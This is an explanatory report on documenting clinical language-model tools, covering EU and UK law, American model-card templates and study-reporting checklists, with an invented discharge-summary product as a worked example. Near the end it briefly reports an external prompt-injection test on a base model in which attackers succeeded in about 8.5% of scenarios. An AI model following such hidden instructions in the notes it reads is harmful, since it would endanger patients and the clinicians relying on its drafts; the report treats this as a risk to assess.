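| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Relevant information, "when appropriate" |
| Accuracy | Test methods and data, why the measures suit the system, signed test reports | Expected accuracy and the circumstances that may change it |
| Patient groups | Accuracy for the groups on whom the maker intends the system to be used | Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" |
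| Risks | The full risk-management system | Known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse |
| Human oversight | An assessment of the measures needed | The measures themselves |
| Changes and upkeep | Changes over the product's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale | Changes planned in advance, maintenance, updates and how to keep logs |
| Proof of compliance | Standards applied and the declaration of conformity | No specific entry |

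The row on other companies' models matters most for products built on language models. A hospital could hold complete and lawful instructions for use without learning which model the product runs on. It could argue that it needs this information to interpret the output, but it would do better to require disclosure in the contract. The words "when appropriate" also weaken the entry on training data, and most of the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted that information.

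Article 13 does not require that clinicians see the instructions. Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to competent, trained people, which gives the hospital a reason to pass the instructions on. Whether it does depends on someone being responsible for doing so. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people who worked with AI at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Legal, IT security and data protection departments had a lot of influence over new tools, but it was not always clear who was responsible for the whole process. The researchers recruited partly by word of mouth, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

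The MDR requires its own technical documentation and instructions for use. The technical documentation covers design, risk management, testing and clinical evaluation. The instructions give the intended purpose, patients and users, the expected clinical benefit, performance, and warnings. The AI Act lets a manufacturer put the technical documentation for both laws in one file, and the notified body's device assessment will also cover the AI requirements.

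The AI Act requires much more than the MDR on data, oversight and logs, but only the MDR requires clinical evidence. Under the MDR, a manufacturer may leave out the instructions for a class I or IIa device if people can use it safely without them. Article 13 of the AI Act has no such exception. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* reports that the Commission has moved to permit electronic instructions for health professionals. That suits software, since a printed leaflet goes out of date with the next update.

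Patients and the public see little of this documentation. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and the AI Act does not require manufacturers to publish either document.

### What the supplier of the underlying model owes

A company that builds a clinical product on another firm's language model has to document a component it did not make. Article 53 of the AI Act gives it some help. Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to do four things:

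- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

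Annex XII lists the minimum information that a model's maker must give companies building on the model. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also covers how to integrate the model, the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results or anything about medicine. However, Article 53 requires enough information for the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. A company can use this to ask for more, but the maker may protect its trade secrets. Under a voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, makers undertake to supply necessary further information within 14 days except in unusual circumstances.

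Article 25 will give the company a stronger position when it starts to apply to devices in August 2028. It requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, added AI models to the components the article names and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But Article 25 does not oblige anyone to supply a model for medical use, so a supplier that dislikes the terms can refuse the business. Until August 2028, a company depends on Article 53 and on what it can negotiate.

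Under another part of Article 25, anyone who gives a finished general system, such as a chatbot, a high-risk purpose becomes its legal "provider" and takes on the documentation duties. The original maker must then hand over documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The omnibus exempts the original maker from these duties if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that officially adopts a general assistant for diagnosis could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without the maker having to give it any of this help.

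### Dates and pending changes

The following dates are adopted law:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR, including its technical documentation and instructions for use |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce Article 53, and national authorities' enforcement powers under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models released before August 2025 |
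| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices, including Articles 11, 13 and 25 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

National enforcement may start later than the table suggests, because in practice it can begin only once member states have set up their authorities (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

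The postponement gives device makers one more year than the original Act did, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Lawmakers postponed the rules because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Products on sale before August 2028 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A product built on a language model may not keep this exemption for long, because replacing its base model could well count as a significant change.

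The omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and those in the size band just above, use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. More significantly, the Commission must adopt measures by 2 August 2027 that limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The duties in Articles 11 and 13 are among those it can limit, so their requirements for devices could shrink before they apply.

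Article 50 of the AI Act already requires systems that generate text, including those outside the device rules, to mark it as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. A drafting tool that condenses a week of notes into a page may not qualify for this exemption.

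A separate proposal could exempt devices from most of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), adopted on 16 December, would amend the MDR and move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Makers of Section B products follow their own sector's law, and Articles 11 and 13 do not apply directly. The omnibus moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI rules into machinery law by August 2028.

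Lawmakers considered doing the same for devices while negotiating the omnibus. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into sector law, but the Council, which represents the member states, kept the two sets of rules in parallel. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, has an interest in a single procedure.

The question is open again. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee approved the device reform. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right.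 Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 should work from the adopted dates. Even if the proposal passes, device law could still require much of the information in Annex IV, as will happen for machinery.

### Britain

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU rules that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Under the 2002 regulations, much clinical software falls into class I, for which the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the product without an outside body first checking the documents. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move much of this software into higher classes.

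Device makers in Britain must supply the information people need to use a device safely, but the law does not list what this must include for AI. The MHRA mainly expects a clear statement of intended purpose. Under its 2023 guidance, the statement should describe what the software does and how, for which patients and users, and in what setting. If it is vague, nobody can judge whether the evidence fits the use. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

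Much of the detail comes instead from two NHS clinical safety standards, which apply in England to health software whether or not it is a device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that introduces the software. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and produce a hazard log and a linked clinical safety case report. The hazard log lists ways the software could harm a patient. The report sets out the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

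A supplier's hazard log for a drafting tool like Stanford's might include the risk that a draft leaves out a completed course of antibiotics. The log would give a possible cause, such as the tool reading notes but not the medication chart, and the possible harm, which is that the next doctor prescribes the course again. It would then list the controls, such as a link from the draft to the chart and a compulsory review, and rate the likelihood and severity of harm before and after them. A model card might report only how many drafts had omissions, without describing how an omission could harm a patient or what should prevent it.

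The supplier gives its safety case to the hospital, which then writes its own. The hospital cannot just copy the supplier's, because compulsory review by doctors reduces the risk only if the hospital makes sure it happens.

In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance applying these standards to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Suppliers need a safety case under DCB0129, and the organisation using the scribe needs its own under DCB0160, as well as a data protection assessment. Clinicians must check each note before it enters the record, and organisations must train staff and monitor errors once the scribe is in use.

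In the same guidance, NHS England considers plain transcription unlikely to be a device, but says that a scribe using generative AI to summarise probably is one and needs at least class I registration. This differs from the view that the Groningen summarising tool is not a device. The laws and the products differ, but a vendor selling in both places may find that the same function has a different status in each. Class I registration should not reassure a hospital much, because it rests on the manufacturer's own declaration. In June 2025 NHS England warned that some staff were using scribes that did not meet its requirements, and in January 2026 it published a register of suppliers that had certified their own compliance.

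### Compared with the United States

The three systems differ most over a tool that drafts notes for a clinician to edit. After 28 December 2026, US federal law will require no documentation for it. EU law requires neither a technical file nor instructions for use if the tool has no medical purpose. In England, the supplier and the hospital must each write a safety case whether or not it has a medical purpose. The EU is stricter than the United States on tools that suggest treatments, because it regulates them as devices even when a clinician can check the reasoning.

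In June 2024, before the US repeal, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published joint guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators asked manufacturers to consider who needs information, including patients and hospital administrators as well as clinicians, and to provide it when each needs it. The content was close to that of a model card: intended use, users and patients, the device's role in the clinical workflow, performance, risks, known biases and gaps in the data, and, where available, how the device reaches its output. The regulators also recommended designing the information with its users and showing some of it on screen during use instead of leaving it all in a manual. The principles were never binding, and they did not apply to most drafting tools because they covered only devices.

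## What professional bodies and journals expect

Once the HTI-1 requirement ends on 28 December 2026, the information an American hospital receives about a note-drafting tool will depend on what the hospital asks for and which template the vendor prefers. Professional bodies publish templates for product cards, and medical researchers have written checklists for reporting studies of language models. All of these are voluntary for vendors, and they differ in length, in who wrote them and in whether anyone looks at the answers.

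### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The best-known American template comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit body of hospitals, companies and professional groups. CHAI's *Who we are* reports nearly 3,000 member organisations, of which 218 are health systems and 75% are from industry. The draft "applied model card" that CHAI (2024) released for comment names 15 contributors from outside its staff, eight of whom worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

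The blank form fills two pages. It starts with the product's name, developer, version, release date, regulatory approval and a contact for reporting problems. The rest falls into five blocks:

- uses and directions: intended use and workflow, users, patients, how to use the tool, and the settings and uses the developer cautions against
- warnings: known risks, limitations and biases, and the clinical risk level
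- "trust ingredients": the output, the type of model, any foundation model (a general model such as GPT-4o) underneath, input and development data, steps against bias, maintenance, security, funding, and whom the developer consulted
- key metrics: one box each for usefulness, fairness and safety
- resources: trials, papers, reimbursement, and whether the developer recommends telling patients or seeking their consent

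In each metrics box, the developer states the goal of the measure, the result, what the result means, the type of test, the test data and the reasons for testing that way. CHAI does not prescribe the measures. It has planned a sample card for each common use, starting with sepsis and discharge summaries, and these would make products easier to compare than the general form does.

CHAI's definition of a "prospective" test could mislead a buyer. CHAI uses the word for a test that evaluates performance before real-world use, but researchers normally use it for a test on new patients as they arrive, which is stronger evidence than a test on old records. A hospital that sees the word on a model card should ask the vendor which kind of test it ran.

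The developer, either a vendor or a hospital that built its own tool, fills in the card. CHAI intends the card for products with a particular use and excludes general foundation models. The maker of a discharge summary tool would therefore write a card that names the base model and its version.

CHAI's instructions cite the matching paragraph of HTI-1 beside many of the entries, so that a vendor could meet the federal rule and CHAI's request with the same work. Those paragraphs will be removed on 28 December. The removal also affects Duke's Model Facts label, to which Duke's group added fields to help meet HTI-1, as DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains. CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the web page for the current version, still describes the card as a draft and as a way to meet HTI-1.

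Adoption is hard to measure. In February 2025, CHAI announced a public registry of completed cards with 36 supporting organisations, including Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine. The page still lists 36. An organisation can support the registry without publishing a card in it. The list does not include Microsoft, Oracle or Epic, although Microsoft and Oracle staff helped draft the form. Cost should not explain their absence, since Healthcare Dive reports that uploading a card is free and open to non-members.

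The registry's checks are light and do not include testing the model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, CHAI planned to use mostly automated software to find missing entries and send incomplete cards back. The article calls a listing a CHAI "stamp of approval" for a correctly completed card, which a busy purchaser could easily mistake for approval of the product. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) states more clearly that the registry does not certify products.

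The case study also reports that fifteen health systems compared their purchasing reviews and found that cards covered much of the descriptive information they wanted. The cards lacked information about continuous monitoring, the response to incidents, how the vendor governs its own suppliers and how it looks after data. These topics matter a great deal for a language-model product because the supplier of the base model can change that model after the sale.

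Nabla, which makes an AI scribe, has published one of the cards for a language-model product. CHAI's *Nabla Ambient AI* lists support for more than 55 specialties and patient instructions in over 35 languages. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), which matches the card's contents to risk-management requirements, reports an average accuracy of 95% and a warning about complex medical terms in difficult audio. A children's clinic that works in Spanish cannot judge from an average how well the scribe will perform there, so it would have to ask Nabla.

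Nabla also rates its own clinical risk as low, reasoning that the AI makes no clinical decisions, although a missed allergy in a note can still harm a patient. For this entry, CHAI's instructions refer developers to a framework that device regulators wrote for software with a medical purpose, and it fits a scribe badly.

### What the Joint Commission expects of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, announced a partnership with CHAI that it said would promote good practice in over 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, followed in September 2025. It is for hospitals, not developers, and covers seven subjects: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training.

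Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI recommends that a hospital buying a tool ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it evaluated bias and for which populations, what risks and limitations it knows of, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. The two organizations call a model card such as CHAI's "a great way to collect this information". Once the tool is in use, the vendor and the hospital's monitoring team should have a channel for reporting model changes, so that the team can run an unplanned check if needed.

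The guidance also covers ward staff. At a minimum, a hospital should write down how users will get documentation and training suited to their role, and staff should know where to find information about a tool. The voluntary guidance is broader on this point than HTI-1 was.

Joint Commission and CHAI say that hospitals should check a tool more often the closer it is to patient care decisions. Tools that inform clinical decisions need frequent checks, and documentation tools can have periodic ones. This is sensible for a hospital with few staff to spare, but it gives weight to the risk level the vendor assigns to its own tool. A tool that writes discharge summaries belongs in both groups, because the next doctor acts on the summary.

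In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, open to any healthcare organisation, accredited or not. The programme does not certify individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hospitals can prepare with eight playbooks that CHAI (2026) published a few days earlier, one of which covers managing third parties such as vendors. Certification might lead more hospitals to demand cards, but it doesn't make vendors' answers more accurate.

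### The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization

Physicians have reason to want documentation. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for a meeting that the American Medical Association (AMA) hosted, notes that physicians remain legally and professionally responsible for decisions that AI has influenced, even when they cannot see a system's limitations.

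The AMA's principles of November 2023 list what developers should disclose, including regulatory status, intended patients and practice setting, limitations, and the origin, size and diversity of the training data. The AMA also called for the law to require transparency where possible. In June 2025 it added that an independent body such as a regulator or medical society, not the developer, should judge whether a clinical AI tool is explainable.

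The AMA's *AI tool evaluation guide* teaches physicians to read model cards using five domains of questions, and it requires no technical expertise. The AMA does not issue a card of its own, and the guide leaves each practice to decide what risk is acceptable. The guide is useful for a small clinic without a governance committee, provided the clinic's vendor has written a card.

The World Health Organization (WHO) writes mostly for governments. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which accept and produce text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance is about 100 pages long and makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and the organisations that deploy models. It advises developers to design models for well-defined tasks and to involve patients and health workers from the start.

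The WHO recommendation most relevant to documentation is that governments should require audits and impact assessments after release for models used on a large scale. Independent third parties would carry these out and publish the results, broken down by users' age, race or disability. A model card is the developer's own account, so even a very good one would not meet this recommendation. The WHO provides no form to fill in, and its guidance is more useful to a health ministry drafting rules than to a vendor or hospital that must document a tool soon.

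### Specialty societies

Radiologists have the largest collection of cards. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) launched ATLAS, a free online library, in November 2025, and now counts more than 230 cards for models and datasets in 31 subspecialties. Contributors can use a template, and an AI tool can draft a card from existing documents. Software checks each card's format and links before publication.

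Some ATLAS cards include unfavorable findings. RSNA's card for *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)* lists the clinical benefit as "not established" and includes the underlying bias study's conclusion that the model may be unsafe in clinical use because it performs unequally across patient groups. A company has little reason to publish such a card about a product it is trying to sell.

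AID-RT, the radiotherapy card, shows what a specialty gains by writing a template itself. Its working group came out of a workshop of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, in 2023. Barragán-Montero and colleagues had three main complaints about general cards:

- They leave too much of the content and format to the writer, so a clinic cannot line up two products.
- They omit details that change how well an imaging model works, such as scanner settings and the patient's position.
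- Some have no proper place to record versions and the reasons for changes.

An earlier study supported them. It applied three general templates to a model that outlines throat tumours on scans and concluded that each template needed adapting.

The group of 16 experts from 13 institutions revised the AID-RT card over five rounds and settled disagreements by majority vote. They included only one company representative at first so that hospitals and researchers could decide what they wanted to know, then brought in three companies and two outside clinics in the fourth round. Most members of CHAI's drafting group came from industry. The forms reflect this difference, with most entries compulsory in AID-RT but many in CHAI's marked "if applicable" or "if available".

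Of AID-RT's 198 fields, 140 apply to any model. The other 58 are each specific to one of three tasks: turning one type of image into another, outlining organs and tumours, and predicting radiation dose. The card proposes measures for each task, and the writer must give the mean, range and standard deviation of any measure they report and explain how they calculated it. They must also state what counted as the right answer during training and how the developers handled disagreement between the experts who supplied it.

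The card also has a section that a clinic can repeat for each set of its own patients. The vendor would typically supply the technical entries and the clinic would add its local results, which keeps both in one document. The card has its own version number, so a reader can see when someone added a newly discovered limitation.

A completed card can easily exceed ten pages, and Barragán-Montero and colleagues acknowledge that it may overload readers. They are also unsure how well it will suit foundation models, for which details such as scanner settings may matter less. The three tasks the card covers produce images, outlines or dose maps, so the task-specific fields would give little help to a radiotherapy department buying a letter-drafting tool. The method would still transfer to text tools. A template for discharge summaries, for example, could define what an omission is and who counts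 omissions, which no general card does.

### Reporting guidelines for journals

Journal guidelines are checklists of what researchers should report about a study. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, has 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as a sepsis score, whether the model uses regression or machine learning.

It fits language models less well. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which examines radiology research, gives two reasons. A language model can give different answers to the same input, because it draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. It has also been trained on so much public text that researchers cannot be sure it had not already seen the test questions.

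Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues therefore published an extension, TRIPOD-LLM, in *Nature Medicine*, in January 2025. It has 19 main items with 50 sub-items. Fourteen of the main items apply to every study, and the rest depend on whether the researchers built, adapted or only tested a model, and on its task, such as summarising or answering questions. The items fall into these groups:

- Title, abstract and introduction: what the study did, the clinical setting, the intended users and the objective.
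- Data: where the text for training, tuning and testing came from, the dates it covers, and how the researchers cleaned it.
- Model and methods: the model's name and version, how recent its training data are, and the settings that control how it generates text.
- Output and annotation: how the researchers measured the quality of the text, who graded it, with what instructions, and how well the graders agreed.
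- Prompting and tuning: how the researchers wrote and chose the prompts, which data they used to do so, and any further training of the model.
- Computing, ethics and openness: computing resources, ethical approval, funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, access to data and code, and the involvement of patients or the public.
- Results: the patients or documents in the study, performance, and any updates to the model.
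- Discussion: interpretation, limitations, and what using the model in practice would require, including human oversight.

The CHART statement, published in several journals in August 2025, covers studies of chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice. Its 12 items and 39 sub-items were developed through a survey of 531 people and settled with a panel of 48 experts. Researchers should identify the exact model, publish the prompts, say when and how they questioned it, define a good answer and say who judged the answers. The date matters because a company can change a public chatbot without notice. A study of a chatbot's advice to patients should use CHART, and a study of a tool that drafts discharge summaries should use TRIPOD-LLM.

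Other study designs have their own checklists. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* lists CONSORT-AI for randomised trials of AI and SPIRIT-AI for the protocols of those trials. Frutuoso (2025), in *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, provides checklists that match study types to guidelines.

Researchers often omit information that these guidelines call for. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots. None of the studies gave its prompts in full, three did not describe them at all, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they frequently gave incomplete information on data, often omitted details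 of prompting, and seldom addressed fairness. Many of these studies may have begun before the guidelines existed, so the findings are still weak evidence of whether the guidelines work.

A completed checklist is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers usually fill in their own and outside readers may not agree with their answers. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, for example, has a TRIPOD-LLM checklist completed by its own researchers. Barragán-Montero and colleagues describe a test in which six researchers independently scored ten radiotherapy papers using modified versions of the original TRIPOD and a related tool for judging bias. Their agreement was no better than chance, partly because some questions were ambiguous or combined several points. Hospitals should read a paper's methods section rather than count the items ticked on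 its checklist.

### What a study report adds to a card

According to MedOne Systems, the Nabla card cites a randomised trial in which clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with a score of 2.8, and there was one mild adverse event. To interpret 2.8, a reader needs to know the scale, who gave the ratings, how many notes they had seen and how they decided that an error was clinically significant. A trial report should contain all of that. It also describes the doctors who worked without the scribe, so a reader can tell whether their notes were any better.

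Researchers independent of the vendor can also report results that a vendor would leave out, but they can report only what the vendor lets them see. In Groningen, Epic kept its prompt secret, so the researchers could not have satisfied TRIPOD-LLM's items on prompting. A hospital negotiating a contract could ask for permission to publish the prompt, or at least to read it.

A study covers only the version that the researchers tested, whereas a card can be updated as the product changes. The two work best together when the card cites the study and states which version and settings the study covered. CHAI's form has space for the citation under "resources", but a vendor can enter a paper about an older model there, so anyone checking the card should compare the version numbers.

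### The templates compared

| Template | Purpose | Main readers | Length | Language models | Does anyone check the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI applied model card | Describe a health AI product | Purchasers, governance committees | Two pages blank, about four completed | Yes, with an entry for the base model | Mostly automated check for completeness, if in the registry |
| Model Facts label, version 2 | Inform users of a product, with HTI-1's items | Clinicians, governance committees | One page originally, now with extra fields | Designed around predictive tools | No |
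| ATLAS card | Make imaging models and datasets easy to find and compare | Radiologists, researchers, developers | A structured web page | Accepts foundation models for imaging | Automated check of format and links |
| AID-RT | Document a radiotherapy model and a clinic's own tests | Physicists, clinicians, researchers | 198 fields, often over ten pages | Unsettled for foundation models | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Report a study of a prediction model | Researchers, journal reviewers | 27 items | Poor fit | Editors and reviewers, if the journal requires it |
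| TRIPOD-LLM | Report a study of a language model | Researchers, journal reviewers | 19 items, 50 sub-items | Yes | Editors and reviewers, if the journal requires it |
| CHART | Report a study of chatbot health advice | Researchers, journal reviewers | 12 items, 39 sub-items | Yes, for chatbots | Editors and reviewers, if the journal requires it |

For a product built on a language model, CHAI's card is the sensible starting point, because it has a place for the base model and other hospitals may already know the layout. The card is weak on the evidence behind its metrics. A developer can fix much of this by adding the TRIPOD-LLM details on prompts, settings and graders, and a hospital can attach its own results in a separate section, as AID-RT allows.

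## How to write the document for a language model, entry by entry

CHAI's card, with TRIPOD-LLM's details added, gives a developer good headings, but a hospital depends on what the developer writes under them. This section uses an invented product, WardDraft, sold by an invented company, Larkfield, as its example. WardDraft collects a patient's notes from the health record, sends them with a prompt to a general-purpose language model, and shows a doctor a draft of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. The model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and Larkfield pays to use. All the figures for WardDraft are made up, but the studies and laboratory documents are real.

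### Identity and version

At least four parts of such a product can change separately: Larkfield's software, the prompt, the base model, and any library of documents the tool searches. The developer should give a version or date for each. The card should also include a safety contact and its own version number.

- Weak: "WardDraft, powered by the latest GPT technology."
- Better: "WardDraft 2.3, released 12 October 2026. Prompt version 14. Base model: GPT-6 Astra, release of 3 September 2026. Guidance library of 1 October 2026. Card version 2.3.1. Report safety problems to the clinical safety officer, whose number is on the draft screen."

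The product's version number should change when the prompt changes. In *MedGemma*, a guide to its open models for medicine, Google tells developers that a changed prompt needs the same level of validation as any other adaptation. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* is a good example of version numbering because it gives each of the three variants its own number and creation date. A developer can see that one is at 1.0.1 and the other two are still at 1.0.0.

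### Intended and excluded uses

Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, propose that every clinical language model have a "clinical boundary" entry with three parts: the user's role, when in the work the tool is used, and the checks that must follow. The group is little known and tested its card only on synthetic notes, but the three parts are useful limits for a tool whose model will respond to almost any request.

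- Weak: "WardDraft supports clinicians throughout the discharge process."
- Better: "WardDraft drafts the hospital course on the day of discharge, for a doctor to edit and sign. Do not use it for the medication list, because it does not read the medication chart. Do not use it to decide whether a patient is ready to go home, or to write instructions for patients."

Under excluded uses, the developer should list what staff are likely to try and explain why each use would go wrong. Lists of excluded uses tend to fill up with legal disclaimers instead, such as a reminder that the tool does not replace medical judgement. Larkfield could ask the wards in its pilot what else they had used the drafts for, for example pasting them into referral letters.

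### Users and patients

This entry should describe the patients in the developer's test, who are nearly always a narrower group than the patients in a hospital.

- Weak: "Suitable for all adult inpatients."
- Better: "For doctors who have treated the patient or read the record. Tested on adults who spent 2 to 30 days on general medical wards, with notes in English. Not tested on children, maternity or intensive care patients, or patients with some notes on paper."

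Two published studies show how an evaluation can end up covering a narrow group of patients. In the week of the Groningen study, 1,065 patients left the hospital, but only 300 had a finalised letter by a doctor, and Mehri and colleagues could not check whether those 300 resembled the rest. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a London hospital group built on GPT-4. The group's doctors chose 52 patients they had treated themselves, aiming for variety. Both selections are reasonable in a study, but a developer who cites either study needs to state on the card which patients it covered.

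### Inputs, prompts and retrieved documents

Carenzo and colleagues also made many decisions before the model wrote a summary. They left out some nursing notes and ward meeting notes as less informative. They removed existing discharge summaries, which would have given away the answer. When a patient's notes exceeded the model's limit of about 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), they split the notes into five overlapping parts and had the model remove repetition before it wrote the summary. A fact could disappear at any of these steps. The cloud service's default content filter also blocked some clinical notes because it classed their language as violent, and the team had to reconfigure it.

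- Weak: "WardDraft uses the full patient record."
- Better: "WardDraft reads admission, progress, specialist and operation notes. It does not read the medication chart, laboratory results, vital signs, imaging reports or nursing notes, so it knows about a result only if a doctor wrote it in a note. If the notes are too long, it drops the oldest progress notes and warns you."

If Larkfield wants to keep its prompt secret, as Epic does, it can still describe the instructions in it, especially those about what to leave out. The Groningen prompt included an instruction to omit routine or non-critical details, and a doctor who knows that will look for missing details differently.

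Some tools also search a library of documents and pass the relevant passages to the model, which is called retrieval. WardDraft does this with each hospital's guidance on follow-up after discharge. The hospital needs a list of the documents with the date of each, the name of whoever updates them, and an explanation of what the tool does when it finds nothing or finds two documents that conflict. "Grounded in trusted guidelines" is a poor description because it gives none of this. The developer should also say whether the draft links each statement to its source. Stanford's MedAgentBrief added citations to reduce hallucinations, according to TechTarget. A citation lets a doctor check a sentence quickly, but it does not prove that the sentence matches the passage.

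The model must be tested with the same inputs it will receive in use. Mehri and colleagues withheld existing hospital course notes from the model so that it had to summarise independently. If the live tool receives such notes, it may copy old mistakes from them, and a test without the notes would not reveal this.

### Base model and its supplier

A hospital needs the supplier's name, the exact release, the settings, and the terms on which the supplier can change the model.

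- Weak: "Uses a state-of-the-art language model with enterprise-grade safety."
- Better: "Uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fixed to the release of 3 September 2026, at medium reasoning effort. Our contract gives us 60 days' notice before OpenAI retires this release. If the model is unavailable, WardDraft shows an error and does not switch to another model."

The settings matter because laboratories do not test all of them. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting and capability at the highest, so neither set of results matches a product that runs at a setting in between. The sentence on switching is included because the first release of Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model.

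Larkfield can fill in part of its card from the supplier's documents, and those for an open medical model cover more of it than those for a general one. The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the card for MedGemma 1.

| Subject | From OpenAI's system card | From Google's MedGemma 1 card | What the product's developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release date, dated corrections | Version and date of each variant | The release and settings in the product |
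| Training data | A general description | Names of public datasets, mention of licensed ones | Its own examples and any further training |
| Medical performance | Scores on health questions | Scores on exam questions, images and synthetic records | Errors in real drafts |
| Safety | Tests of harmful requests and hidden instructions | Tests of harmful content, mainly in English | Tests with clinical notes, inside the product |

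The tests of hidden instructions deserve a hospital's attention because WardDraft reads letters from outside the hospital. In one external test of GPT-6 Astra, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. The scenarios involved coding and operating a computer, so the figure does not apply to a summarising tool, but the test shows that the weakness still exists.

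Silent updates, where a supplier changes a model but keeps its name, are the hardest part of the entry. OpenAI warns in its system card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. The name alone therefore does not identify which model a developer tested. A change can also make a model better at one task and worse at another. Google's smaller MedGemma model, which is the general model Gemma 3 with added medical training, scored higher than Gemma 3 on medical exam questions (64.4 against 50.7) but lower on questions about synthetic patient records (67.6 against 70.9).

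If it can, Larkfield should use its contract to keep the supplier on one release of the model. It should also rerun a set of test records on a schedule, whether or not anyone has announced a change. If the supplier won't agree to keep to one release, the entry should read: "The supplier may change this model without telling us. We rerun 100 test records every Monday, so a change could go unnoticed for a week."

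### Training and adaptation data

Larkfield has never seen GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI says only that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Writers may be tempted to pad this entry.

- Weak: "Trained on a vast and diverse range of medical data."
- Better: "OpenAI trained the base model and has not told us which documents it used. We do not know whether they included clinical notes. We did not train the model further. Our prompt contains four example summaries, which doctors at one hospital chose from real general medicine cases with identifying details removed."

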